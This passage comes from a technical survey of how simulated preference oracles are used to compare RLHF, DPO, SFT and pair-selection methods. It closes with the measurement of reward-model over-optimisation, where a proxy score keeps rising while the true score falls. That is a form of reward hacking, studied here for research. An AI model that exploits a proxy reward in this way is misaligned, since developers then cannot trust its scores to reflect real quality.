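Relative sizes matter when a method has to weigh one gain against another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a gamble. A safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning w. The risky action is better on average if w is 11 and worse if w is 9. Hard labels are the same in both cases, since winning beats playing safe and playing safe beats losing, so no number of them can identify the better action.

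Sampled labels contain the missing information, but extracting it may take a lot of data. In this gamble, labellers who followed the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the safe outcome to the win about 12 times in 100,000 if w were 9, and about 2 times in 100,000 if w were 11. Knox and colleagues also tested gambles in ten small grid worlds, with 3,000 labelled pairs for each. When the risky option could win 100 or lose 1,000, a learner that modelled preferences using sums of rewards did badly in all ten worlds with hard labels and reached near-optimal behaviour in all ten with sampled labels. When the option could win 1,000 or lose 50, it did badly in all ten with either kind of label.

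RLHF similarly trades off a higher score against a larger KL divergence. DPO has a related problem with hard labels. Because every label for a pair is the same, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit scores grows. If a pair instead has many labels sampled at a preference of 0.60, its loss is lowest when the model's implicit preference is also 0.60.

Most datasets, however, have only one label for each pair. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that this makes it hard to infer the strength of preferences from choices alone. A reward model has to combine evidence from pairs it represents as similar, and may do this badly. Sampling therefore preserves information about preference strength across the dataset, but each label contains very little of it.

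Dwaracherla and colleagues use different outputs from the simulator for training and evaluation. During training, the method submits 32 pairs at a time and receives one sampled choice for each. For evaluation, the experimenters average the simulator's exact probabilities, because they would need more comparisons to get a stable win rate from yes-or-no choices. If the probabilities average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, their variance is 0.04, while the variance of yes-or-no choices is 0.24, so the choices would require six times as many prompts for the same precision. This seems the best arrangement for most purposes, because the method learns from the kind of label that people provide and the experimenter can still use the oracle's probabilities.

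### Adding mistakes on purpose

An oracle with hard labels gives the same verdict every time, whereas people disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. The simplest way to imitate this is to reverse each label with a fixed probability ε. If a label favoured y₁ with probability p before the flips, it now does so with probability

$$q = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1 - p) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

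At AlpacaFarm's flip rate of ε = 0.25, q = 0.25 + 0.5p. If two labels from a deterministic oracle each have an independent 25% chance of being flipped, the probability that they agree, either both right or both wrong, is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. This is close to the 65% agreement between people comparing summaries in the DPO paper.

The following table compares the labels that each rule produces for a close pair and a clear one.

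| Rule | Chance that y₁ wins if p = 0.60 | Chance that y₁ wins if p = 0.90 | Chance that two labels agree if p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Sharpened at T = 0.2, then sampled | 0.88 | above 0.999 | 0.79 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard, with 25% flips | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Sampled, with 25% flips | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.505 |

Randomly flipping hard labels makes them look noisy, as human labels do, but labels for close and clear pairs are equally likely to be flipped. A learner therefore gets no more information about the strength of a preference than it would from unflipped hard labels.

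Uniform flips in the evaluation verdicts don't change the ranking of trained models by win rate, because the win rate after flipping rises linearly with the original one. If a quarter of verdicts are flipped, a win rate of 60% becomes 55%, and one of 70% becomes 60%. The gap is half as wide, so distinguishing the two models takes about four times as many verdicts. Flips in the training labels can still change the ranking of training methods, since wrong labels may do more harm to a method that fits individual labels closely.

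Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same rate of agreement. Two labels would agree 62.5% of the time if people were unanimous about a quarter of the pairs and split evenly over the rest. Extra labels would not help with the evenly split pairs, whereas with uniform flips a majority vote over enough labels is right about every pair. Agreement between different annotators would also be 62.5% if half of them never made a mistake and the other half answered at random. An experimenter could then get perfect labels by finding and dropping the careless annotators, which is impossible if everyone has the same error rate.

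Knox and colleagues have some evidence on whether people make uniform errors. They fitted several models of choice to 1,812 human preferences between short clips of a delivery game, then gave each model an extra parameter for a constant chance of answering at random. Answering at random is equivalent to uniform flips at half the rate. To three decimal places, the extra parameter did not improve the models' predictions of held-out choices. The experimenters had taught the participants the game and removed those who failed a comprehension test, so ordinary labellers may well make more random errors.

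Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around more varied mistakes. It simulates people who compare clips of robots walking or handling objects, and it knows the true reward for each clip. Starting from a perfect teacher, Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

- The "mistake" teacher reverses 10% of its labels at random.
- The "stochastic" teacher samples from the Bradley-Terry model, so most of its errors are on close pairs.
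- The "myopic" teacher gives less weight to earlier moments. Each step back from the end of the clip counts for 10% less, so a reward ten steps before the end has about a third of its full weight.
- The "equal" teacher declares a tie when the two rewards are similar.
- The "skip" teacher refuses to choose when neither clip reaches a minimum reward.

Myopia, unlike the other errors, is systematic. The same teacher makes the same mistake when asked again, so collecting more labels only makes the learner fit the wrong reward more closely. A judge that gives too much weight to the last paragraph of an answer would have a similar flaw, which randomly flipping labels could not reproduce.

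Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, with ten runs per condition. Both often performed poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On a difficult task, making a four-legged robot walk, labels from the equal and skip teachers were more useful than perfect labels. One likely reason is that a perfect teacher always picks a winner, even when the difference is negligible, and the learner then treats that difference as important. A tie is more informative in such cases, so an oracle that must always pick a winner may be a worse teacher than one that can decline to pick. Label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces labels of 0 and 1 with less extreme values, did not protect the algorithms from wrong labels.

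### Labels that suit the learner

The way an experimenter produces labels can give some methods an advantage. For example, labels flipped at a uniform rate don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, even if the oracle's scores did. Suppose a deterministic oracle ranks A above B and B above C, and the experimenter flips 25% of its labels at random. The labels then favour A over B 75% of the time, and B over C equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they should favour A over C 90% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time. An ordinary reward model cannot represent these labels correctly, but a method whose loss includes a flip rate can. If that method does better in such an experiment, the result shows only that it handles the kind of error the experimenter chose to add.

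Knox and colleagues tested the effect of such a match directly. Most earlier work on learning from clips of behaviour assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has the larger sum of rewards because it has not yet been penalised, but the car that escapes has the lower regret.

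One experiment used two rules, reward sum and regret, to generate preference labels in 100 random grid worlds, then trained a learner based on each rule on both sets of labels. Each learner did best with labels from its own rule. The reward-sum learner did better with regret labels than the regret learner did with reward-sum labels. When each learner had 30 labels from its own rule, the regret learner reached near-optimal behaviour in 83 worlds and the reward-sum learner in 73.

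The reward-sum learner and the regret learner each do better when the labels come from their own preference model. An experimenter who used only one label generator would therefore have declared its matching learner the better method. For the delivery game, human preferences could settle which method was better. The regret model predicted them with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for reward sums and 0.69 for guessing. With few human labels, the regret learner also reached near-optimal behaviour more often than the reward-sum learner.

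All the methods in Dwaracherla and colleagues' study fit a Bradley-Terry model, so the match between labels and learner is unlikely to favour one method over another. It would be a more serious problem in a comparison with a method that does not assume that model.

One precaution is to generate labels in more than one way. Kaufmann and colleagues did this for ResponseRank, a method that learns how strong preferences are from extra signals, such as how quickly an annotator answers. They simulated choices and response times with an extended Bradley-Terry model and with a drift-diffusion model, a psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. They also gave groups of simulated comparisons different response speeds, as if they came from different annotators. ResponseRank beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model in every simulation, and matched it with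 only 61–83% as much data.

In some of the simulations, a competing method used the same formula as the label generator to link response times to preference strength, but it ignored the differences in speed between groups. It did worse than the ordinary reward model, which ignored response times altogether.

Kaufmann and colleagues then tried ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between language-model answers. Response times did not help there, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent rating and justifying their choices. Both simulators had assumed that people answer faster when their preferences are stronger, so switching between them could not have exposed this problem. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair was a better signal and raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by three percentage points.

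## Comparing training methods under the judge

An experimenter who has a judge and a rule for turning its outputs into labels can compare training methods in six steps.

1. Choose one starting model for all the methods. Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b on every answer in each dataset, preferred or not, so that it imitated the data without favouring the better answers.
2. Relabel the pairs with the oracle.
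3. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same set. This matters for a dataset like OpenAssistant, where three ranked answers to one prompt make three overlapping pairs.
4. Train each method on the labels alone, and use the validation set to choose its settings and to decide which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to keep.
5. Sample answers to the test prompts from each trained model and from the starting model.
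6. Have the same oracle compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's, and average its probabilities to get the win rate.

In the fourth step, a method can benefit from the oracle beyond the labels it provides. Zhang and Ranganath avoided this by using loss to choose checkpoints. Sun and colleagues chose settings and checkpoints by the oracle's average score on 1,024 validation prompts. All of their methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is still fair, but the win rates are probably higher than a team with only a batch of labels could expect.

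### The win rate of an ideal solution

Besides giving a method the exact classifier, an experimenter who knows it can calculate the win rate that the method would reach if its training worked perfectly. The calculation starts from the average preference for an answer y, which is the probability that the oracle prefers y to a random answer from the starting model:

$$q(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim p(y_0 \mid x)}\big[\, p(l = 1 \mid x, y_0, y) \,\big]$$

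SFT on preferred answers learns to imitate the winners. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model, half of all answers win, and y makes up a share 2p(y | x)q(x, y) of the winners. A model that imitates them perfectly has a win rate of 2E[q²]. Since q averages 0.5 for every prompt, this is the formula that Zhang and Ranganath prove:

$$\text{win rate of SFT} = 0.5 + 2\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\big[\, q(x, y) \,\big]$$

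SFT gains nothing if the oracle rates all of the starting model's answers equally, and gains most if the model produces a mixture of good and bad answers.

An example that Zhang and Ranganath use for a different purpose shows the size of the effect. A model gives answers a, b and c to a single prompt with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The oracle prefers a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6, so under the Bradley-Terry model it prefers a to c with probability 0.931. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as 0.5, the average preference for a is

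$$q(a) = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.931 = 0.872$$

In the same way, q(b) is 0.500 and q(c) is 0.407. The variance is 0.1 × 0.372² + 0.5 × 0² + 0.4 × 0.093² = 0.0173, and the win rate after SFT is 0.5 + 2 × 0.0173, or about 0.535.

| | Average preference | Starting model | After ideal SFT | After ideal RLHF or DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a | 0.872 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
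| Probability of b | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probability of c | 0.407 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Win rate | | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.686 |

Even perfect SFT gives the best answer only 17% of the time. Sharpening the preferences at T = 0.2, as in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, would raise the SFT win rate to 0.598, but no oracle can raise it above two-thirds. If the oracle compares three random answers from the starting model with each other, at most one can beat both of the others, so the chance that the first does so is at most 1/3. This chance is E[q²], and the SFT win rate is 2E[q²].

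A stricter filter can exceed this limit. If the experimenter kept a winning answer only when the oracle gave it a probability above 0.8, the training set in the example would contain only a. A model trained on it would have a win rate of 87.2%, the highest possible here. But the filter would discard about five-sixths of the pairs, and applying it requires the oracle's probabilities as well as its labels.

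RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the average log-odds in its favour:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim p(y_0 \mid x)}\big[\operatorname{logit} p(l = 1 \mid x, y_0, y)\big]\right)$$

With β = 1, the factors for a, b and c are in the ratio 13.5 : 1.5 : 1, which gives the last column of the table. At β = 0.1 the ideal model almost always answers a and comes very close to 87.2%. So in theory RLHF and DPO should beat SFT by a wide margin when β is small.

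DPO's loss is a less reliable guide to progress than its ideal solution might suggest. Zhang and Ranganath compare two models on the same prompt. The first gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33, and the second gives them 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01. The first has the lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64), but it also has a slightly lower win rate (about 69% against just over 70%) and a slightly larger KL divergence from the starting model. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss can therefore mean choosing the worse model, even with unlimited data.

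A real language model can give too many different answers to list, so an experimenter has to estimate these ideal win rates from a sample of the starting model's answers. The estimate is least reliable when β is small, because nearly all the weight then falls on the few best answers in the sample.

### SFT, DPO and RLHF on Pythia

Zhang and Ranganath compared observed win rates with these ideal ones. They tested SFT, DPO and a family of methods that includes RLHF. Every method in the family uses PPO to maximise some function of the preference probability, minus β times the KL divergence. Standard RLHF maximises the log-odds, which it gets from a reward model. The variants maximise either the probability itself, which amounts to maximising the win rate, or the logarithm of the probability.

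Each objective was run with three classifiers: the reward model, a second pairwise judge trained on the oracle's labels, and the oracle itself. Four values of β and two datasets bring the total to 72 combinations.

On OpenAssistant, SFT and DPO with stronger regularisation came close to their expected win rates, while DPO with weaker regularisation fell short. RLHF fell well short, and its results did not improve steadily as β got smaller, although in theory they should have. DPO's shortfall may be partly because Zhang and Ranganath chose checkpoints by validation loss. Their own analysis shows why this is risky, and they recommend choosing by win rate instead.

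One experiment replaced the reward model with the oracle to test whether the reward model's errors were holding RLHF back. The table below gives some of the resulting win rates over the starting model, in per cent, with the published errors in brackets.

| Dataset | β | PPO maximises log-odds from the reward model (standard RLHF) | PPO maximises log-odds from the oracle | PPO maximises win rate under the reward model | PPO maximises win rate under the oracle |
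|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.001 | 70.46 (0.87) | 41.99 (1.65) | 65.71 (0.95) | 65.34 (0.93) |
| Anthropic | 0.01 | 63.93 (1.24) | 55.13 (1.07) | 64.59 (0.95) | 66.42 (1.01) |
| Anthropic | 0.1 | 69.44 (0.90) | 50.28 (1.21) | 69.94 (0.99) | 68.39 (0.94) |
| Anthropic | 1 | 54.60 (0.67) | 48.55 (0.44) | 51.72 (0.59) | 45.14 (0.44) |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 | 62.05 (3.65) | 49.55 (3.06) | 62.00 (3.55) | 52.13 (2.47) |
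| OpenAssistant | 0.01 | 63.95 (3.38) | 44.34 (2.61) | 51.98 (2.96) | 66.69 (1.29) |
| OpenAssistant | 0.1 | 66.72 (1.16) | 53.66 (2.87) | 54.29 (2.16) | 66.21 (1.22) |
| OpenAssistant | 1 | 58.45 (1.82) | 46.15 (1.55) | 50.42 (1.38) | 52.31 (1.25) |

Training with the oracle, which is the exact classifier, did not systematically help. When PPO maximised the log-odds, the oracle gave worse results than the reward model in all eight settings, and in five of them the trained model did worse than the model it started from. When PPO maximised the win rate, the oracle did better than the reward model in four settings and worse in four. Over all 24 settings for each classifier, the average win rate was 53.6% with the oracle, 57.6% with the reward model and 58.0% with the second judge.

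Zhang and Ranganath then tested which factors predicted the win rate. Runs with a better training loss tended to have a higher win rate (p = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵ in a rank correlation test). Neither the choice of classifier (p = 0.968) nor β (p = 0.133) showed such a relationship, and pairwise tests of the objectives gave p-values between 0.54 and 0.87. They conclude that how well a run is optimised matters more than its objective or the accuracy of its classifier. This would reverse the theoretical ranking in practice, because SFT is the easiest of the three methods to optimise and RLHF the hardest.

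### Is optimisation the bottleneck?

The best evidence for this conclusion comes from comparing two ways of scoring a new answer. The experimenter can use the reward model's score alone, or subtract from it the score of a random answer from the starting model. The subtraction does not change which model is best, but it makes each training update noisier. On the Anthropic data at β = 0.001, leaving it out raised the win rate from 51.79% to 70.46%. If the method had been finding its ideal solution, the two figures would have been about the same.

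This result also complicates the test with the exact classifier. The oracle can only compare two answers, so its version of PPO had to use a random answer from the starting model for each update, which added noise that standard RLHF avoided. In a fairer comparison, where the reward model had the same handicap, it still did better in seven of eight settings, so the noise cannot be the whole explanation.

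Another possible cause is sharpening. At T = 0.2, the log-odds reward for a judge's probability of 0.80 rises from 1.4 to 6.9. This could make PPO's updates erratic, and it weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The oracle's disadvantage disappeared when the reward was the probability itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the poor results with the exact classifier come largely from the scale of its outputs.

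The p-values support only limited conclusions. If the test covered all 72 runs, p = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.45, so training loss accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the win-rate rankings. We would also expect some correlation because the loss measures success at an objective built from preference probabilities. The p-value of 0.968 doesn't show that the classifier has no effect. The oracle did much worse than the reward model with one objective and about as well with another, and a test that pools all the objectives can easily miss such a pattern.

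The PPO settings are a further reason for caution. Zhang and Ranganath tried three learning rates, on OpenAssistant only, and left almost everything else at the software library's defaults. PPO is sensitive to such settings, so different ones might have got much closer to the ideal win rate with the same model and data. They also used only one model size, 2.8 billion parameters. A model of that size may be unable to represent the ideal solution, in which case a better optimiser could not close the whole gap.

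Sample size matters most for comparisons between individual cells. With 100 prompts and one comparison per prompt, the standard error at a 70% win rate would be about 4.6 points if nearly all the oracle's verdicts were close to 0 or 1. The published errors for the Anthropic data are mostly around 1 point. They may come from sampling several answers per prompt, but sampling more answers to the same 100 prompts does not measure how the result would change with other prompts.

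The errors also don't appear to include differences between training runs, which could be large. On OpenAssistant at β = 0.1, the noisier version of RLHF reached 73.11%, against 66.72% for the standard version, although the noise should have made it worse. Three Anthropic results from different settings are identical, at 69.94 with an error of 0.99. Either those models had collapsed to the same behaviour or someone copied a number by mistake.

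Together, these results are good evidence that PPO with these settings did not reach the optimum of its objective. Rafailov and colleagues saw something similar in their sentiment experiment, where DPO beat PPO even when PPO had the true reward. An exact classifier could still be useful to a method that optimises well.

### When the optimiser works

Sun and colleagues tested larger models and left out PPO. They started from versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and used 120,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from the starting model, then used the one with the highest oracle score as the winner and a randomly chosen one as the loser.

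Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, in this case these pairs. They included DPO; SimPO, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model; and KTO, which treats each answer as either good or bad. Online methods generate new answers during training and need a score for each. One was RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The other was the paper's own method, online RPO, which trains the language model so that its implicit scores for four answers match the judge's scores. Both online methods ran once with the oracle's scores and once with those of a reward model trained on the labelled pairs.

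The table gives win rates over the starting model on 1,024 test prompts. The figures for the smaller model are averages of three runs with 95% confidence intervals, and those for the larger model come from single runs.

| Method | Source of scores or labels | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Oracle's labels | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | Oracle's labels | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 79.6 |
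| KTO | Oracle's labels | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 68.9 |
| RLOO | Oracle, throughout training | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 78.5 |
| Online RPO | Oracle, throughout training | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 85.7 |
| RLOO | Learned reward model | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 52.6 |
| Online RPO | Learned reward model | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 52.9 |

Replacing the exact classifier with a learned reward model lowered online RPO's score by 21 points on the smaller model and 33 on the larger one. Online RPO beat DPO when it could query the oracle, but DPO won easily when both had only the oracle's labels. The second comparison is the relevant one for developers whose preference data comes from people.

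Differences in the optimisers and reward models help reconcile the two studies. A better classifier can't help much if the optimiser fails to exploit it, and Zhang and Ranganath's reward models shared a base model with their oracle and were already close to it. Sun and colleagues had optimisers that worked better and an oracle much larger than their learned reward models. They also trained those reward models for only one pass through the data and left the question of how to train them well outside the study's scope, so 21 and 33 points may be near the upper end of the loss from using a learned classifier.

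The choice of optimisation method still affected the results in their experiment. When both methods used the same exact scores, online RPO beat RLOO by seven points on the larger model, where several RLOO runs crashed during training.

An offline version of RPO used the oracle's actual scores, which indicate how much better the winning answer was. It did no better than DPO, at 69.1% against 70.5% on the smaller model. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to four made no clear difference. So the information that hard labels discard helped little here, though it can matter a great deal in theory.

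Additional rounds of training helped far more. Sun and colleagues repeated the process with the 70-billion-parameter model, starting each round from the latest version. Offline RPO rose from 75.9% to 85.2% and then 90.3%, and online RPO from 85.7% to 88.3% and then 90.1%. By the third round, online training no longer had an advantage. Each new offline round requires the oracle to score a fresh set of answers, which costs little here but would be expensive with human labellers.

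The choice of test prompts can also change the result. Training on real user prompts gave a higher win rate than training on synthetic ones when the test prompts came from real users (70.5% against 67.3%). On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a public benchmark for instruction-following, training on synthetic prompts gave a slightly higher win rate (73.3% against 71.6%), though the intervals overlap. Results on MT-Bench, another public benchmark, fluctuated too much to show which was better.

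### Choosing which pairs to label

The two 2024 studies on choosing pairs to label compared selection strategies rather than training methods. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoided the optimisation problem by not training the language model. At each step, Gemini Nano generated 100 answers to a prompt, and a selection strategy picked two for the oracle to compare. They trained a small reward model on the oracle's labels. To measure progress, they used this reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers to each of 2,048 test prompts, and the oracle compared these picks with ordinary Gemini Nano answers. Differences in win rate could therefore come only from the reward model and the pairs it was trained on.

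They compared four strategies:

- Passive sampling takes two random answers.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers that the current reward model scores highly.
- Infomax trains ten small reward models and picks the pair whose outcome they disagree about most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten models at random and takes its favourite answer, then does the same again until it has two different answers.

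Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about 3,000 labels to reach the win rate that passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on and then fell behind, probably because it kept selecting answers for labelling that were already clearly poor. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best.

Because Dwaracherla and colleagues knew the oracle's exact probabilities, they could also examine how one strategy recovered from a mistake that another did not. For one test prompt, the oracle preferred the first of two answers with probability 0.575. The reward models trained by double Thompson sampling at times favoured the wrong answer, but their disagreement indicated that they were still uncertain, and after 40,000 labels they favoured the right one. The single model used in Boltzmann exploration had no measure of its own uncertainty and ended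 up favouring the wrong answer. With human labellers, establishing which answer was right would take hundreds of verdicts on this pair alone.

The tenfold saving depends on the set-up. The strategies could choose among 100 answers to each prompt, and the final model needed 100 answers for every reply. The study doesn't show how much of the saving would remain if the labels were used to train the language model itself.

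Yang and colleagues started with a Llama 3 model that had already been through one round of DPO, and sampled eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. DPO's implicit scores predict a winner for every pair, and the gap between the two scores shows how confident the prediction is. They sent the oracle either the pair with the smallest gap, the pair with the largest gap or a random pair, then trained the model on the oracle's labels and measured its win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval.

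Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps gave the best results, and training on those with the largest gaps gave the worst. The model's predictions agreed with the oracle on about 55% of the small-gap pairs and 60–63% of the large-gap ones, so the labels for small-gap pairs gave it more new information. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the 15,000 others made the model worse. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, the model trained on small-gap pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined.

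Yang and colleagues also tried dividing 30,000 prompts between the three rounds in different ways. Under the oracle, win rates were 19.06% when the number of prompts rose each round, 19.57% when it stayed constant and 19.41% when it fell. With GPT-4 as a second evaluator, they were 12.05%, 13.11% and 13.49%. The paper recommends using more of the prompts early, but this beat an even split only under GPT-4. The differences are also small for a benchmark of 805 prompts, where a win rate of 19% has a standard error of up to 1.4 points.

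*Random Is Hard to Beat*, the 2026 study with several oracles, is less encouraging about selection, as its title suggests.

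## Measuring over-optimisation when the true score is known

Over-optimisation happens when the proxy's score keeps rising after the true score has begun to fall. One win rate for each finished model can be enough to compare training methods, but an experimenter studying over-optimisation has to measure the true score at many points during training. Most of these measurements are of text that no person has rated, and the text from late in training may least resemble the preference data.

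Measuring over-optimisation requires too many scores for human raters to provide. For the best-of-n curves in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both the proxy and the oracle. Generating and scoring the answers took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At ten seconds per answer, human raters would need almost 35,000 hours. Researchers had often noticed over-optimisation before 2022, but the expense of human ratings had kept them from measuring it carefully.

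### The gold reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the expense by using an oracle. They reused the set-up of InstructGPT, the company's early instruction-following model, and took its 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model gave hard labels to 100,000 of these pairs. The researchers trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labelled pairs and kept the other 10,000 for validation. They dropped two even smaller proxies that barely beat guessing.

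They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They shifted every score so that the starting model averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

Best-of-n has a convenient property here, which is that one large batch of answers gives the whole curve. Suppose the experimenter has N answers to a prompt, ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, and draws n of them at random. The answer with rank k is the proxy's favourite in the draw with probability

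$$w_k = \binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

because the other n − 1 answers must all come from the k − 1 ranked below it. Multiplying each answer's gold score by its w and adding up the results gives the expected gold score of best-of-n, for any n up to N.

### Two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They found by trial and error that two simple formulas fit, one for each way of optimising:

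$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In both, α determines the early gains and β determines the later losses. This β is different from the one that weights the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β. One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.

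If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches the peak at n of about 1,400.

| n | KL divergence in nats | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
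| 12,500 | 8.43 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, 16 samples give almost 80% of the best possible score. After the peak, the score falls very gradually because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n can go well past the peak without anyone noticing. At n = 60,000 the score is within 7% of its peak, and it would take about 200 billion samples to bring it back to zero.

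The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its height is βd, so a small change in β moves the peak a long way. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats with a score of 1.79. Lowering β to 0.35 moves it to 41 nats and 2.24. The curve's formula must be wrong near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the result extrapolated much worse.

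The best evidence for the best-of-n curve is that it predicted new data, since anyone who tries enough formulas will find one that fits existing data. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve still fit. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning curve from low divergences to higher ones, but they had not chosen its form in advance in the same way. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which matters because a developer without an oracle can see only those scores.

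### What moves the peak

Larger proxies help, and the improvement follows a regular pattern. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β fall as the proxy grew. They could therefore predict the peak score for a given proxy size.

More data also helps, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on average, and four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684 with no change in the gold score after optimisation. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a much better gold score, so the proxies needed more examples, not more training steps. Larger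 proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts other internal OpenAI findings and may be specific to their set-up.

The size of the language model had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

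At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to PPO's settings, most of which they left at the defaults.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it. A language model can change in ways that affect neither reward model's score, and these changes add to the divergence. A safe KL budget for one method is therefore a poor guide for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

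### Why the true score rises and then falls

Noise in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If an answer's proxy score is some amount above average, its expected true score is above average by only a fraction of that amount:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

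With equal variances, the true score rises by only 1 when the proxy score rises by 2. It still rises whenever the proxy score does, so noise of this sort cannot produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text that differs from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They interpret α as reflecting the noise and β as reflecting these failures on unfamiliar text. This interpretation is sensible, but they did not test it separately.

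The 2022 study did not explain the square root of the KL divergence and had no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer an explanation for both in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, and choosing it produces a divergence of about log n. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the divergence even if the selection is perfect.

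The data set a second limit. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers and reveals nothing about the rest. Combining the limits, Aouad and colleagues prove that with a KL budget of K the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

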